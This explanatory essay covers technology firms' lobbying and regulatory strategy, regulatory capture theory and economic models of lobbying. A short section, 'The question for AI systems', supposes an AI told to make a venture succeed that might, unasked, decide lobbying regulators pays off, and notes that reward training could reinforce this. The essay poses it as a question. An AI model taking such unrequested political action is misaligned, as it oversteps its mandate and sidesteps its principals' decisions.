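# Lobbying and regulatory strategy in the success of technology firms, and what they imply for AI systems given business goals

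## Why a technology venture's success depends on rules

Lobbying is communication with lawmakers or officials, directly or through paid agents, that aims to influence a public decision. Technology firms lobby for much the same reason as banks and oil companies: their earnings depend partly on laws and regulations, which they can try to change. A firm's regulatory strategy is its plan for dealing with the rules it faces. It may plan simply to obey them, or it may also seek an exemption, go to court or press for a different rule. "Political work" is the wider term for everything a firm does to shape public decisions, including lobbying, lawsuits, election spending and asking customers to write to their representatives.

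This dependence is easy to see with new technology, because the people who wrote the existing rules often didn't anticipate it. US car-safety standards, for instance, were written for cars with a driver who needs a brake pedal and a rear-view mirror. A company can have a working driverless car, eager passengers and a rich parent company, and still not be legally allowed to charge a fare.

### Five ways rules affect income

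Rules affect a venture's income by determining whether it may operate, how much it spends on compliance, what harms it is liable for, how governments buy technology, and what barriers its rivals face.

Without regulatory permission, a technology venture may have no income at all. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, makes a vehicle with no steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal standards for cars, and its papers on the case note that a manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle or put it into interstate commerce unless it meets all of them. So Zoox carried passengers in four cities for free, as part of testing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to launch paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026). It had served more than half a million riders by the time it set 10 August 2026 as the date of its first paid rides, the Los Angeles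 Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026) reported. NHTSA made the fares possible by exempting Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, as set out in its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The regulator can withdraw it, and Zoox still needs state and local approvals, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

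Permission can also be too narrow to build a business on. US drone companies had to seek case-by-case exemptions to fly beyond the operator's line of sight, which *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes as a severe limit on commercial flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule in August 2025, eleven months late, and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The wait makes it harder to raise money, because investors don't know what the final rule will be. "Convincing investors relies on certainty of regulatory approach and framework," said Keller Cliffton, head of the drone delivery company Zipline, in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

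A firm with permission still has to pay for compliance. In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency finished rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* put the cost at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses, with a typical business paying between $6,058 and $65,312 at the start and $20,431 a year afterwards. The agency also estimated $282 billion in benefits, which it attributed to less cybercrime, though much of that benefit would go to people other than the firms that bear the cost directly. Across the economy, NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* found that the average US firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, based on data from 2002 to 2014.

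Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Without that protection, a social network would have to vet posts before they appeared or set money aside for damages, and either would make the company much less valuable.

Purchasing law affects which companies can sell to governments. A 1994 federal statute requires US agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued the US Army under that statute in 2016 because the Army planned to commission a custom intelligence system without properly considering software already on the market. Palantir won, and in 2019 the Army chose its software.

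Rules can also raise a firm's income by keeping its competitors out. Economists use the word "rent" for income above what a competitive market would pay, and a rule can create rent by burdening a firm's rivals more heavily. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported driverless vehicles from its standards through a programme closed to American-built ones. The agency opened the programme to domestic makers in April 2025 and conceded in a press release that the old arrangement had put them at a disadvantage (Telematics Wire, *NHTSA issues first ever demonstration exemption to American built automated vehicles*, 2025).

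Rules can create barriers of this kind without naming any firm. Some compliance costs are nearly the same for every firm, so they weigh more on a firm with less revenue. The California agency estimates yearly costs of $16,377 for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one. Small firms do not always bear the heaviest burden, though. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* measured compliance work as a share of wages and found that firms with around 500 employees bear about 47 percent more than the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that they also bear 18 percent more than large ones. If that pattern holds for technology companies, a growing start-up will face the highest compliance costs relative to wages just as it begins to threaten the incumbents. Officials know that rules can protect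 incumbents. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US Department of Transportation, told drone companies that his secretary did not want "lock-in protection for incumbents". The theory of regulatory capture holds that industries often get such protection anyway, through their own efforts.

### What a firm can do about a rule

Before seeking an exemption, Zoox certified in July 2022 that its vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated, and its December 2024 inspection report listed several apparent breaches, according to Asianet Newsable's *US regulator grants exemption for Zoox vehicles* (2025). Zoox applied for the exemption in August 2025 and won it the following July.

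A firm can comply with a rule by changing its product or paperwork, or it can ask the regulator for an exemption on grounds set out in statute, which leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Zoox applied for an exemption on the ground that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. Both routes are legal and ordinary, and NHTSA has a standing procedure for exemption applications.

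Litigation takes the dispute to a judge, who may strike a rule down, read it narrowly or order an agency to follow its own law. The prospect of a lawsuit can matter before anyone files one. When the California privacy agency was considering a stricter draft of its rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", as Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported. The board narrowed the draft, which cut the agency's estimate of the ten-year cost to businesses from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom were also pressing for the change, so it can't be attributed to the threat of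 lawsuits alone, as Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) shows.

Lobbying aims to influence the people who write the rules. de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, define it as the transfer of information in private meetings between interest groups and politicians, their staffs and their agents. The information may be a statistic, a forecast or a threat. The firm spends money on gathering and delivering it but gives none to the politician, which distinguishes lobbying from campaign contributions and bribes. In the United States, lobbying rests on the constitutional right to petition the government, and lobbyists above a certain level of income or spending must register and report their clients, their issues and the sums involved. Organised interests spent $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in 2012. Corporations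 and trade associations account for over 84 percent of interest groups' spending on federal lobbying.

Much of the contact between firms and regulators is more open than a private meeting. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the FAA reopened its drone proposal for public comment in early 2026 and had also held listening sessions with drone manufacturers.

Election spending is meant to change who holds office. US corporations may not give money from their own funds to federal candidates, but they may give to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. De Figueiredo and Richter estimate that interest groups' campaign money came to roughly $750 million a year in 2011 and 2012, about a fifth of the lobbying total.

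For most companies, influencing regulation is a sideline. The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry coined the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses whose plans depend in significant part on changing the law. According to Omari Simmons's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they see traditional corporate lobbying as mostly protecting a firm's existing profits. Pollman and Barry's examples of regulatory entrepreneurship include Uber, which entered cities before the law allowed it. Such conduct can break the law and belongs in a different category from petitions, comments and registered lobbying.

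### The basic calculation

Whether political work is worth the money is, at its simplest, a question of expected value. A rule change is worth pursuing when

(change in probability) × (value if the rule is favourable − value if it is not) > cost

Suppose a venture would be worth $200 million under a favourable rule and $20 million otherwise. The chance of the favourable rule is 50 percent, and $1 million of lobbying would raise it to 53 percent. The lobbying would add 3 percent of the $180 million difference, or $5.4 million, to the venture's expected value, for an expected net gain of $4.4 million. The firm would break even if the lobbying raised the chance by just over half a percentage point.

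By this calculation, lobbying can be worth the money even when it almost never changes the result, because the stake is so large. In about 97 cases out of 100, the firm in the example would have faced the same rule without spending its million dollars.

Three percentage points for $1 million is much more favorable than the estimate in Kang (2015), *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. Kang studied 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008, and estimated that one group would need to spend $3 million or more to shift a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 points, even with nobody else lobbying. At that price, lobbying would not be worthwhile for the venture above, which would spend $3 million for an expected gain of $2.16 million. The stake would have to exceed $250 million to justify the spending. In Kang's data it usually did,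 since the average policy was worth over $500 million to a particular group. Her figures come from federal energy bills, and a city ordinance or an agency's technical rule may cost far less to influence. Still, her figures are consistent with de Figueiredo and Richter's report that only about 10 percent of listed firms lobby on their own behalf and that lobbying rises with the stakes.

Firms with smaller stakes can lobby together. Narrowing the California privacy rules saved businesses about $4.9 billion in total, or roughly $93,000 each over ten years if divided evenly. Few companies would run a lobbying campaign for that sum, but a trade association can run one for thousands of members.

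The change in probability is the hardest term to estimate, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the firm had not lobbied. Kang defines the return as the expected payoff with lobbying minus the expected payoff without it, allowing for how other groups would react. She estimates that competing lobbies cancelled 20 percent of the direct effects. How much lobbying has returned in practice is a separate and contested measurement question.

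The formula also includes only the firm's gains. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, did a similar calculation for society as a whole and estimated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion. A firm's calculation includes such losses, or ethical concerns about the method, only if someone decides to add them.

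### The question for AI systems

Outcome-directed planning means choosing actions by their predicted effect on a result in the world. A founder does this when choosing between another engineer and a lobbyist based on which adds more to the company's expected value. If the founder picks the lobbyist, the lobbying is an instrumental action, one that a person or system takes because it helps to reach some other goal. Zoox, for example, wanted an exemption so that it could charge fares.

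AI developers can produce this kind of behaviour without describing it to the system. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever scored higher. If a developer scored an AI on the profits of a simulated company, training would strengthen whatever tended to come before high profits. That might be a better product or, if the simulation included a regulator, a more persuasive letter to that regulator.

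Suppose someone asks a capable AI to make a technical venture succeed and does not mention politics. The formula's inputs are estimates that business planners routinely make, and for some ventures the calculation will show that a rule change is worth more than any available improvement to the product. Would the AI do this calculation too and act on the result, or would it leave political work alone unless a person asked for it?

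## Regulatory capture theory and its critics

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. For most of the twentieth century, economists saw regulation as a remedy for market failures such as monopoly and pollution. George Stigler of the University of Chicago set out to replace that view in 1971 with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which officials then design and operate "primarily for its benefit". Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, write that it is hard to find a serious discussion of capture in the following forty years that does not cite it.

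In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity prices and found no evidence that regulation lowered them. This left Stigler with the question of why regulation lasted. He later argued that it lasted because it served groups other than consumers.

### What an industry wants and what it pays

Only the state may lawfully force people to hand over money or stop them from trading. Stigler saw four ways for an industry to profit from that power: cash subsidies, control over who may enter the business, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices.

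In Stigler's day, quotas on imported oil cost American buyers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner it attracted. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and he cited three examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal regulators' power to insure new banks had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. The number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

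The other two favours suit particular circumstances. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine. An industry with many firms will struggle to hold a private cartel together, so it may want an official body to set the price.

Political parties can supply these favours in return for votes and for resources such as campaign money, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can legally reward a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

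Voters would need to know about such deals to punish a party for them, but learning about oil quotas takes time, and an election gives each voter only one vote on a whole bundle of policies. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the many people who save a little money from each refusal will not notice.

A regulated industry does not get everything it asks for. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received an allowance equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. Federal reviews of natural gas prices added 5 to 6 percent to the price of gas sold across state lines. Stigler counted such losses as part of an industry's cost of using the state.

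### Why small groups out-organise large ones

Stigler's argument depends on producers being better organised than the public, an idea for which he drew on the economist Mancur Olson. A rule might, for example, add $1 a year to the bills of 100 million households and deliver the $100 million to four equal firms. Each firm would gain $25 million, so any one of them could pay for a $5 million campaign alone and still come out ahead. For a household, an hour spent fighting the rule would be worth more than the dollar it could save. The household would also benefit from repeal whether or not it helped, so it does best to leave the work to others.

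Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, reached the then-unfamiliar conclusion that a large group of rational people will usually fail to pursue an interest they all share, even when they agree on it completely. Exceptions occur when the group can compel its members to contribute or offer them something outsiders don't get. The American Medical Association, for instance, gave doctors a journal they needed and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of those services.

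An industry can often do without such devices because it has so few members. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. The biggest firm in an industry may find it worth paying for most of the lobbying itself, and the smaller firms then benefit without paying their share.

The same logic limits what business can do as a whole. Business has the usual problems of a large group, and Olson thought it no stronger than organised labour or the professions on questions that divide the country. The National Association of Manufacturers had the financial backing of a handful of giant companies and still could not stop measures it opposed. Olson's theory predicts narrow victories for business, such as a tariff, a tax loophole or a licence requirement.

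### The trucking and licensing evidence

Stigler tested his theory on two kinds of state law. One was the limit on truck weight, which every state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. He expected farmers who owned trucks to want high limits and railways to want low ones, especially where rail hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. He also expected the public to accept heavier trucks where roads were better.

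For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held, and the three variables together accounted for about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only a quarter. Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but his table gives road quality a t-value of 1.15 for six-wheel trucks, well below the customary threshold of about 2. The most telling evidence is the load limits in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

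The licensing results were weaker. Stigler tested whether states licensed eleven occupations, from embalmers to lawyers, earlier where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities. Nine of the 22 coefficients were significant, all with the sign he expected, but he called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. For example, he used barbers' numbers from 1930, although 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910. He found what he called "a modicum" of further support by comparing licensed with unlicensed professions.

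These patterns are also consistent with explanations other than capture. Carrigan and Coglianese note that long rail hauls may simply reflect thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. States may also have licensed an occupation earlier where it had more customers to protect. Both explanations fit the theory Stigler wanted to displace. Even the electricity study was less clear than its reputation suggests, since it estimated that regulation had no effect on prices in 1912 but lowered them by about 10 percent in 1937.

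### Peltzman's correction

In Stigler's account, one group gains from regulation at everyone else's expense. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman thought this too simple. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he modelled a regulator who wants the largest possible political majority. Support rises with the industry's profits and falls with the price consumers pay, so the regulator raises the price until the support gained from another dollar of profit equals the support lost from the price increase needed to produce it.

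This regulator always sets the price below the monopoly level. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small cut from there costs the industry almost nothing, while consumers still notice it and are grateful.

A small example shows the trade. Let demand be q = 100 − p, where p is the price, and let each unit cost 20 to make. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. Suppose the regulator values a dollar of profit α times as much as a dollar of consumer surplus, and so maximises

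α(p − 20)(100 − p) + (100 − p)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(120 − 2p) − (100 − p) = 0, and therefore

p = (120α − 100)/(2α − 1)

| Weight on profit (α) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| 5 | 55.6 | 1,580 | 988 | 2,568 |
| No limit (monopoly) | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

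(With α below 1 the formula would put the price below cost, and the firm would close unless somebody subsidised it.)

A regulator who gives a dollar of the firm's profit twice the weight of a dollar to buyers already lets the firm earn 89 percent of the monopoly profit. Raising the price from 46.7 to the monopoly price of 60 would bring the firm another 178 but cost buyers 622, so even this regulator would not do it. Capture in this model is a matter of degree, because the price rises smoothly with α, the weight on the firm's profit, with no threshold at which the regulator becomes captured.

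The harm also depends on what would have happened without the regulator. With α = 2, this biased regulator lowers the price by 13 and leaves the public better off if the firm would otherwise have been a monopolist charging 60. If competition would have held the price at 20, the same regulator more than doubles it. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book they edited, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss call capture "weak" if regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does some net good, and "strong" if the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

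Peltzman also predicted that a politician gains most by regulating an industry whose price is far from the political optimum, either because it is competitive or because it is a monopoly. In the example, the α = 2 regulator would gain almost nothing by regulating an industry already charging 45. He thought this might explain why American governments regulated both railways and telephones, which looked like natural monopolies, and taxis, barbers and trucks, which did not. He admitted that it did not explain why they had been so slow to regulate many small-scale retail and manufacturing businesses.

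### Information, outlook and allies

An unbiased regulator can still set the wrong price. With α = 1, the formula sets the price equal to the product's cost, which the regulator may have to learn from the firm. If the firm could persuade the regulator that a unit costs 46.7, the price would be the same as under a regulator who favours industry two to one.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) built a theory of capture on this dependence. Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. The agency has the time and expertise to find out, though it doesn't always succeed, and Congress relies on its report. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds and claim to have learned nothing.

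In a numerical example with the same demand as before, the firm's unit cost is either 20 or 30. If Congress doesn't know which and wants to be sure of supply, it has to allow a price of 30. A firm whose cost is 20 then sells 70 units and makes a profit of 700. An honest report from the agency would eliminate that profit, so the firm would spend up to 700 to prevent one. Outright bribes are rare. Laffont and Tirole list more common inducements, including the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendships, and a firm's restraint in criticising the agency publicly. All of these are worth less to the agency than they cost the firm. If half the value is lost, the agency can receive at most 350, and Congress can secure an honest report by rewarding a useful one with slightly more than that.

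Congress can also make silence less valuable to the firm, for example by paying it closer to its actual costs. An efficient firm then has less profit to protect, but also less reason to cut costs. The threat of capture therefore harms the public even if nobody is ever captured. In both the 1988 paper and its published version (1991), Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant than when it gains from having Congress informed. Their model assumes that Congress faithfully serves the public, which they concede is an oversimplification.

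Regulators may also side with an industry without any inducement, because they have come to share its views. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in his chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). He argues that regulators are more open to claims from people they identify with, people of higher standing, or people they know socially. The book's introduction quotes a similar accusation from a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, who wrote after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 that agencies "come to identify with the regulated industry". Cultural capture is plausible but hard to test, because it is difficult to tell whether an official agrees with a bank out of admiration for bankers or because the bank is right.

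Industries can find allies outside government too. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", referring to laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because they could sell on Sundays without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could not have supplied themselves.

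The moral case in such an alliance may be sound. Peltzman makes this point about drug approval in later comments reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may well improve health on balance, but it costs so much that large, established companies cope far better than small innovators. Some firms deliberately seek this kind of advantage. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, cite Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

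### Deregulation and other objections

Within a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had begun to dismantle much of the regulation he described. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, it deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing barriers to entry that industries were supposed to value. According to Moot (2004), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk concluded that deregulation restored confidence in the American system of government. Over roughly the same period, Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had opposed.

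Peltzman saw part of this firsthand, as he recounts in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a White House committee that was considering more competition in rail and road freight. Truckers and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, lobbied hard against it, while the railways and shippers, who stood to gain, did little. The plan was abandoned after Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, called a meeting and explained that most of the 435 districts contained some truckers and a Teamsters local. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the old committee's list.

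Peltzman argues that the old arrangement had become too expensive. The largest railway had gone bankrupt, and its losses were falling on the federal budget. Inflation also let politicians win credit for falling prices. In terms of the worked example, the political value of consumers' dollars had risen, meaning that α had fallen.

That is a reasonable account of the 1970s, but it was given after the fact. A theory that attributes a barrier to a high α and its removal to a low one predicts little unless somebody can measure α in advance. Peltzman concedes much of this. He writes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends, and he now limits the claim to what happens in between. Industries often fight the creation of a regulator, but once it exists, they have a large say in what it does because they deal with it every day and the public doesn't.

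Carrigan and Coglianese also argue that Stigler's "as a rule" overstates the power of business, though he also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want. They say he treated legislators and agency staff as one group, although the two answer to different people. Laffont and Tirole's model partly addresses this problem. They also object to his assumption that officials act in their own interest, since some join an agency because they believe in its mission. The usual defence is that assuming simple motives yields clear predictions. Carrigan and Coglianese accept this up to a point and still consider the economic approach to regulation Stigler's lasting contribution.

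Carpenter goes further, arguing in an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Stigler was largely wrong. Drug companies that stood to benefit from the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both "tooth and nail". Stigler also looked only for rules that shut out competitors, and missed what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken a rule meant to protect the public.

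Stigler wrote in 1975 that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, so that if incumbents gained from a rule, helping them was its purpose. Carpenter's main objection, which he supported mathematically, is that incumbents can gain from a rule that was not meant to help them. In his model, the regulator cares only about safety and judges each applicant by past evidence. An old company has a long record and a new one has hardly any, so the regulator is less uncertain about the old company and approves its products more readily. Incumbents therefore gain a lasting advantage without lobbying for it. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fits the behaviour of the Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's does.

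### What would prove capture

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* in The New Rambler, reports the editors' complaint that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show causation. Carpenter and Moss (2013) therefore use a strict definition, close to the one at the head of this section. Under it, anyone who alleges capture has to show what the public interest required, that regulation moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have caused it.

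The first requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. In another ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests looking to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency that departs from its statute to please an industry would then be a possible case of capture. This test works well for corrosive capture but is of little use where the industry shaped the statute, the case that most interested Stigler.

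Most of Stigler's evidence fails this standard. The truck-weight regressions show that laws matched railway interests, but they don't show that railways caused the laws. The Texas and Louisiana limits come closer to meeting it, because the number of stations a truck serves has no obvious bearing on the damage it does to a road. Peltzman's story of 1971 is stronger evidence still, because economists broadly agreed on what the public interest required, the truckers lobbied openly, and a party leader cited their lobbying as his reason for killing the reform. But the story is one man's recollection fifty years later, and he had been on the losing side.

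### From victim to beneficiary

Regulatory capture usually works against new technology firms. The incumbents they threaten already have a trade association and people who know the regulator. A new firm may not have customers yet, and companies that haven't been founded cannot lobby at all. Olson argues in *Collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, that those who would profit from entering a protected industry almost always lack the means to organise. Stigler's example of small refiners is consistent with this, because the generous quotas went to small firms already in the business.

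Rules can then preserve the difference. Carrigan and Coglianese mention grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms from a new requirement and leave entrants with higher costs. Taxi licensing, which Uber faced, is a well-known barrier of this type. High fixed compliance costs can have a similar effect without an exemption. Peltzman attributes the exit of many small American banks to the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

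Some of these obstacles will be Carpenter's kind rather than Stigler's, and a firm should want to know which it faces. Better evidence may be enough if the regulator merely lacks evidence about an unfamiliar product, but it probably won't help if the regulator is protecting incumbents because they support it. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to such a commission, and wrote that the only way to get a different one was to change its political support and what its members were rewarded for. On that view, a new firm needs voters or money as well as a good product.

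If the firm enters the market and grows, its interests change. It has revenue to protect and staff who understand the rules, and it may be one of only a few large companies in its industry. It now benefits from barriers that once cost it money, because they keep out new competitors.

Trucking regulation went from restraining truckers to protecting them in about forty years. In 1930 trucks carried around 4 percent of intercity freight, and railways turned to state regulation to hold them back. Federal licensing followed, and it sheltered licensed truckers from newcomers. By 1971, according to Peltzman, truckers and their unionised workers were the main beneficiaries of freight regulation and lobbied to keep it.

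## How lobbying influences a decision

The truckers who stopped freight reform in 1971 had voters in most congressional districts. Few lobbyists represent voters in so many places. Others may offer campaign money, information, free staff work or a personal connection, and researchers have built a separate model around each. Most lobbying campaigns combine several of these, so it is often hard to tell which one influenced an official.

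### Exchange

The simplest model treats policy as something an industry buys. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, applied it to trade. Each organised industry offers the government contributions that depend on the trade policy it adopts, and the government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions, and W is the welfare of the whole public, including the industry's owners. The weight a is the number of dollars in contributions the government would want in return for a one-dollar loss of public welfare.

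Suppose a tariff would raise an industry's profits by $100 million and cost everyone else $104 million, for a net loss of $4 million. If the government values a dollar of public welfare as much as a dollar of contributions (a = 1), the industry can win the tariff by contributing just over $4 million. If a is 10, it has to contribute just over $40 million, which is still less than it gains. If a is above 25, the required contribution is more than the tariff is worth to the industry, so the industry won't pay it.

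A high weight therefore protects the public from waste much better than from transfers. W is a total, so the $100 million that moves from buyers to the industry cancels out, and only the extra $4 million counts against the tariff.

The government in the model also decides how high to set the tariff. If the owners of organised industries are a tiny share of the population, the tariff rate t for one of those industries follows from

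t/(1 + t) = z/(a × e)

where z is domestic output divided by imports, and e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 percent. With z at 2 and e at 1, a weight of 4 gives a tariff of 100 percent, and a weight of 49 gives one of 4.3 percent.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999) tested the model on American non-tariff import barriers in 1983, in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*. They estimated that the government put a weight of 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, a ratio of 49. (The working-paper version had put the ratio between 50 and 88.) Contributions still mattered, since the data ruled out a government that cared only about welfare. The pattern of barriers broadly fitted the model, but there was only weak support for one of its main predictions, that an organised industry gets more protection when imports are a smaller part of its market.

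Politicians also want votes, which an industry's workforce may be able to supply. In their 2019 review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi report their own finding that an industry's campaign contributions in a congressional district rise with the number of people it employs there, up to about 18,000, and then fall. A very large employer can apparently get a hearing without giving as much. They also describe an Italian study of Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the television company Mediaset. Whenever he was prime minister, firms in heavily regulated industries moved advertising to his channels, which was legal and required no contribution.

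No court will enforce a bargain of this kind, and an explicit one may be a bribe, so both sides depend on reputation and on expecting to deal with each other again. The effects of lobbying would cancel out if every industry were organised and every citizen belonged to a lobby, because the lobbies' combined interest would then be the public's. Olson's argument about large groups explains why that is unlikely.

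### Information

A firm usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator knows that the firm wants approval. Suppose a company asks for permission to run delivery robots on pavements and says they are safe. The regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they are, and will approve them only if it is at least 80 percent sure. A company with dangerous robots would make the same claim, so the regulator learns nothing from it and refuses permission.

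The company may be able to make its claim believable by spending money. Say approval is worth $10 million to a company with safe robots but only $6 million to one with dangerous robots, which would later face recalls and lawsuits. If the company visibly spends $8 million on its campaign, the regulator can infer that the robots are safe, because a company with dangerous ones would lose $2 million by doing the same. The campaign doesn't need to contain any evidence. Bombardini and Trebbi call models of this kind "money-burning" models, and note that everyone can end up better off even though the spending is wasteful. The inference fails if dangerous robots are as profitable as safe ones, for example because the company isn't liable for injuries.

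A regulator that can check the claim doesn't need the company to spend money to make it credible. If an audit of crash records has a 25 percent chance of exposing a lie, a company with dangerous robots has a 75 percent chance of getting its $6 million by lying, so the lie is worth $4.5 million on average. A fine of more than $18 million for any company caught makes lying unprofitable.

Even a claim that is easy to make and that nobody can check may be of some use if the company and the regulator partly want the same thing. The regulator may not believe the company's exact accident figure but may still learn whether the rate is high or low. Opponents also help, since a rival or a pedestrians' group has a reason to bring up whatever the company left out. If only the company can afford to take part, the regulator loses that check.

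Economists have less evidence for this model than for the exchange model, because they rarely know what a lobbyist told an official in private. Bombardini and Trebbi add that the information may help the politician without helping the public. A senator considering a safety rule may want to know both how many accidents it would prevent and how many voters would blame her if a factory closed. A lobbyist can build a reputation for accuracy by answering only the question about voters.

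### Subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbying helps these legislators act on their existing views rather than changing their minds. A legislator may sincerely support a hundred measures but have enough staff to work on only five. If a lobbyist brings her the research, a draft amendment and a speech for one of the others, she needs much less staff time to pursue it, so she does more for it.

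During the 2009 House debate on health care, more than a dozen lawmakers made statements that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech had written in whole or in part. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes the news report that revealed this.

Free staff work helps a lobbyist only if the lobbyist has an ally who can act on it. It won't turn a minority into a majority by itself. It can still distort a legislature's work, because legislators will put more effort into causes whose supporters can afford to help than into others they care about just as much.

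Groups may also lobby friendly legislators to stop opponents from winning them over, as David Austen-Smith and John Wright proposed. A friendly legislator can also pass a lobbyist's arguments on to undecided colleagues, who may be more willing to hear them from her. All these theories predict frequent contact between lobbyists and allies, so counting meetings won't show which is right.

### Access

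A lobbyist with a good argument or a useful draft still has to get an official's attention. John Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House, wrote in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who visited members' offices were "complete mysteries to us". Without long-standing personal relationships, he said, members could not tell the honest ones from the rest. An official who deals with a familiar lobbyist saves time and runs less risk of being misled.

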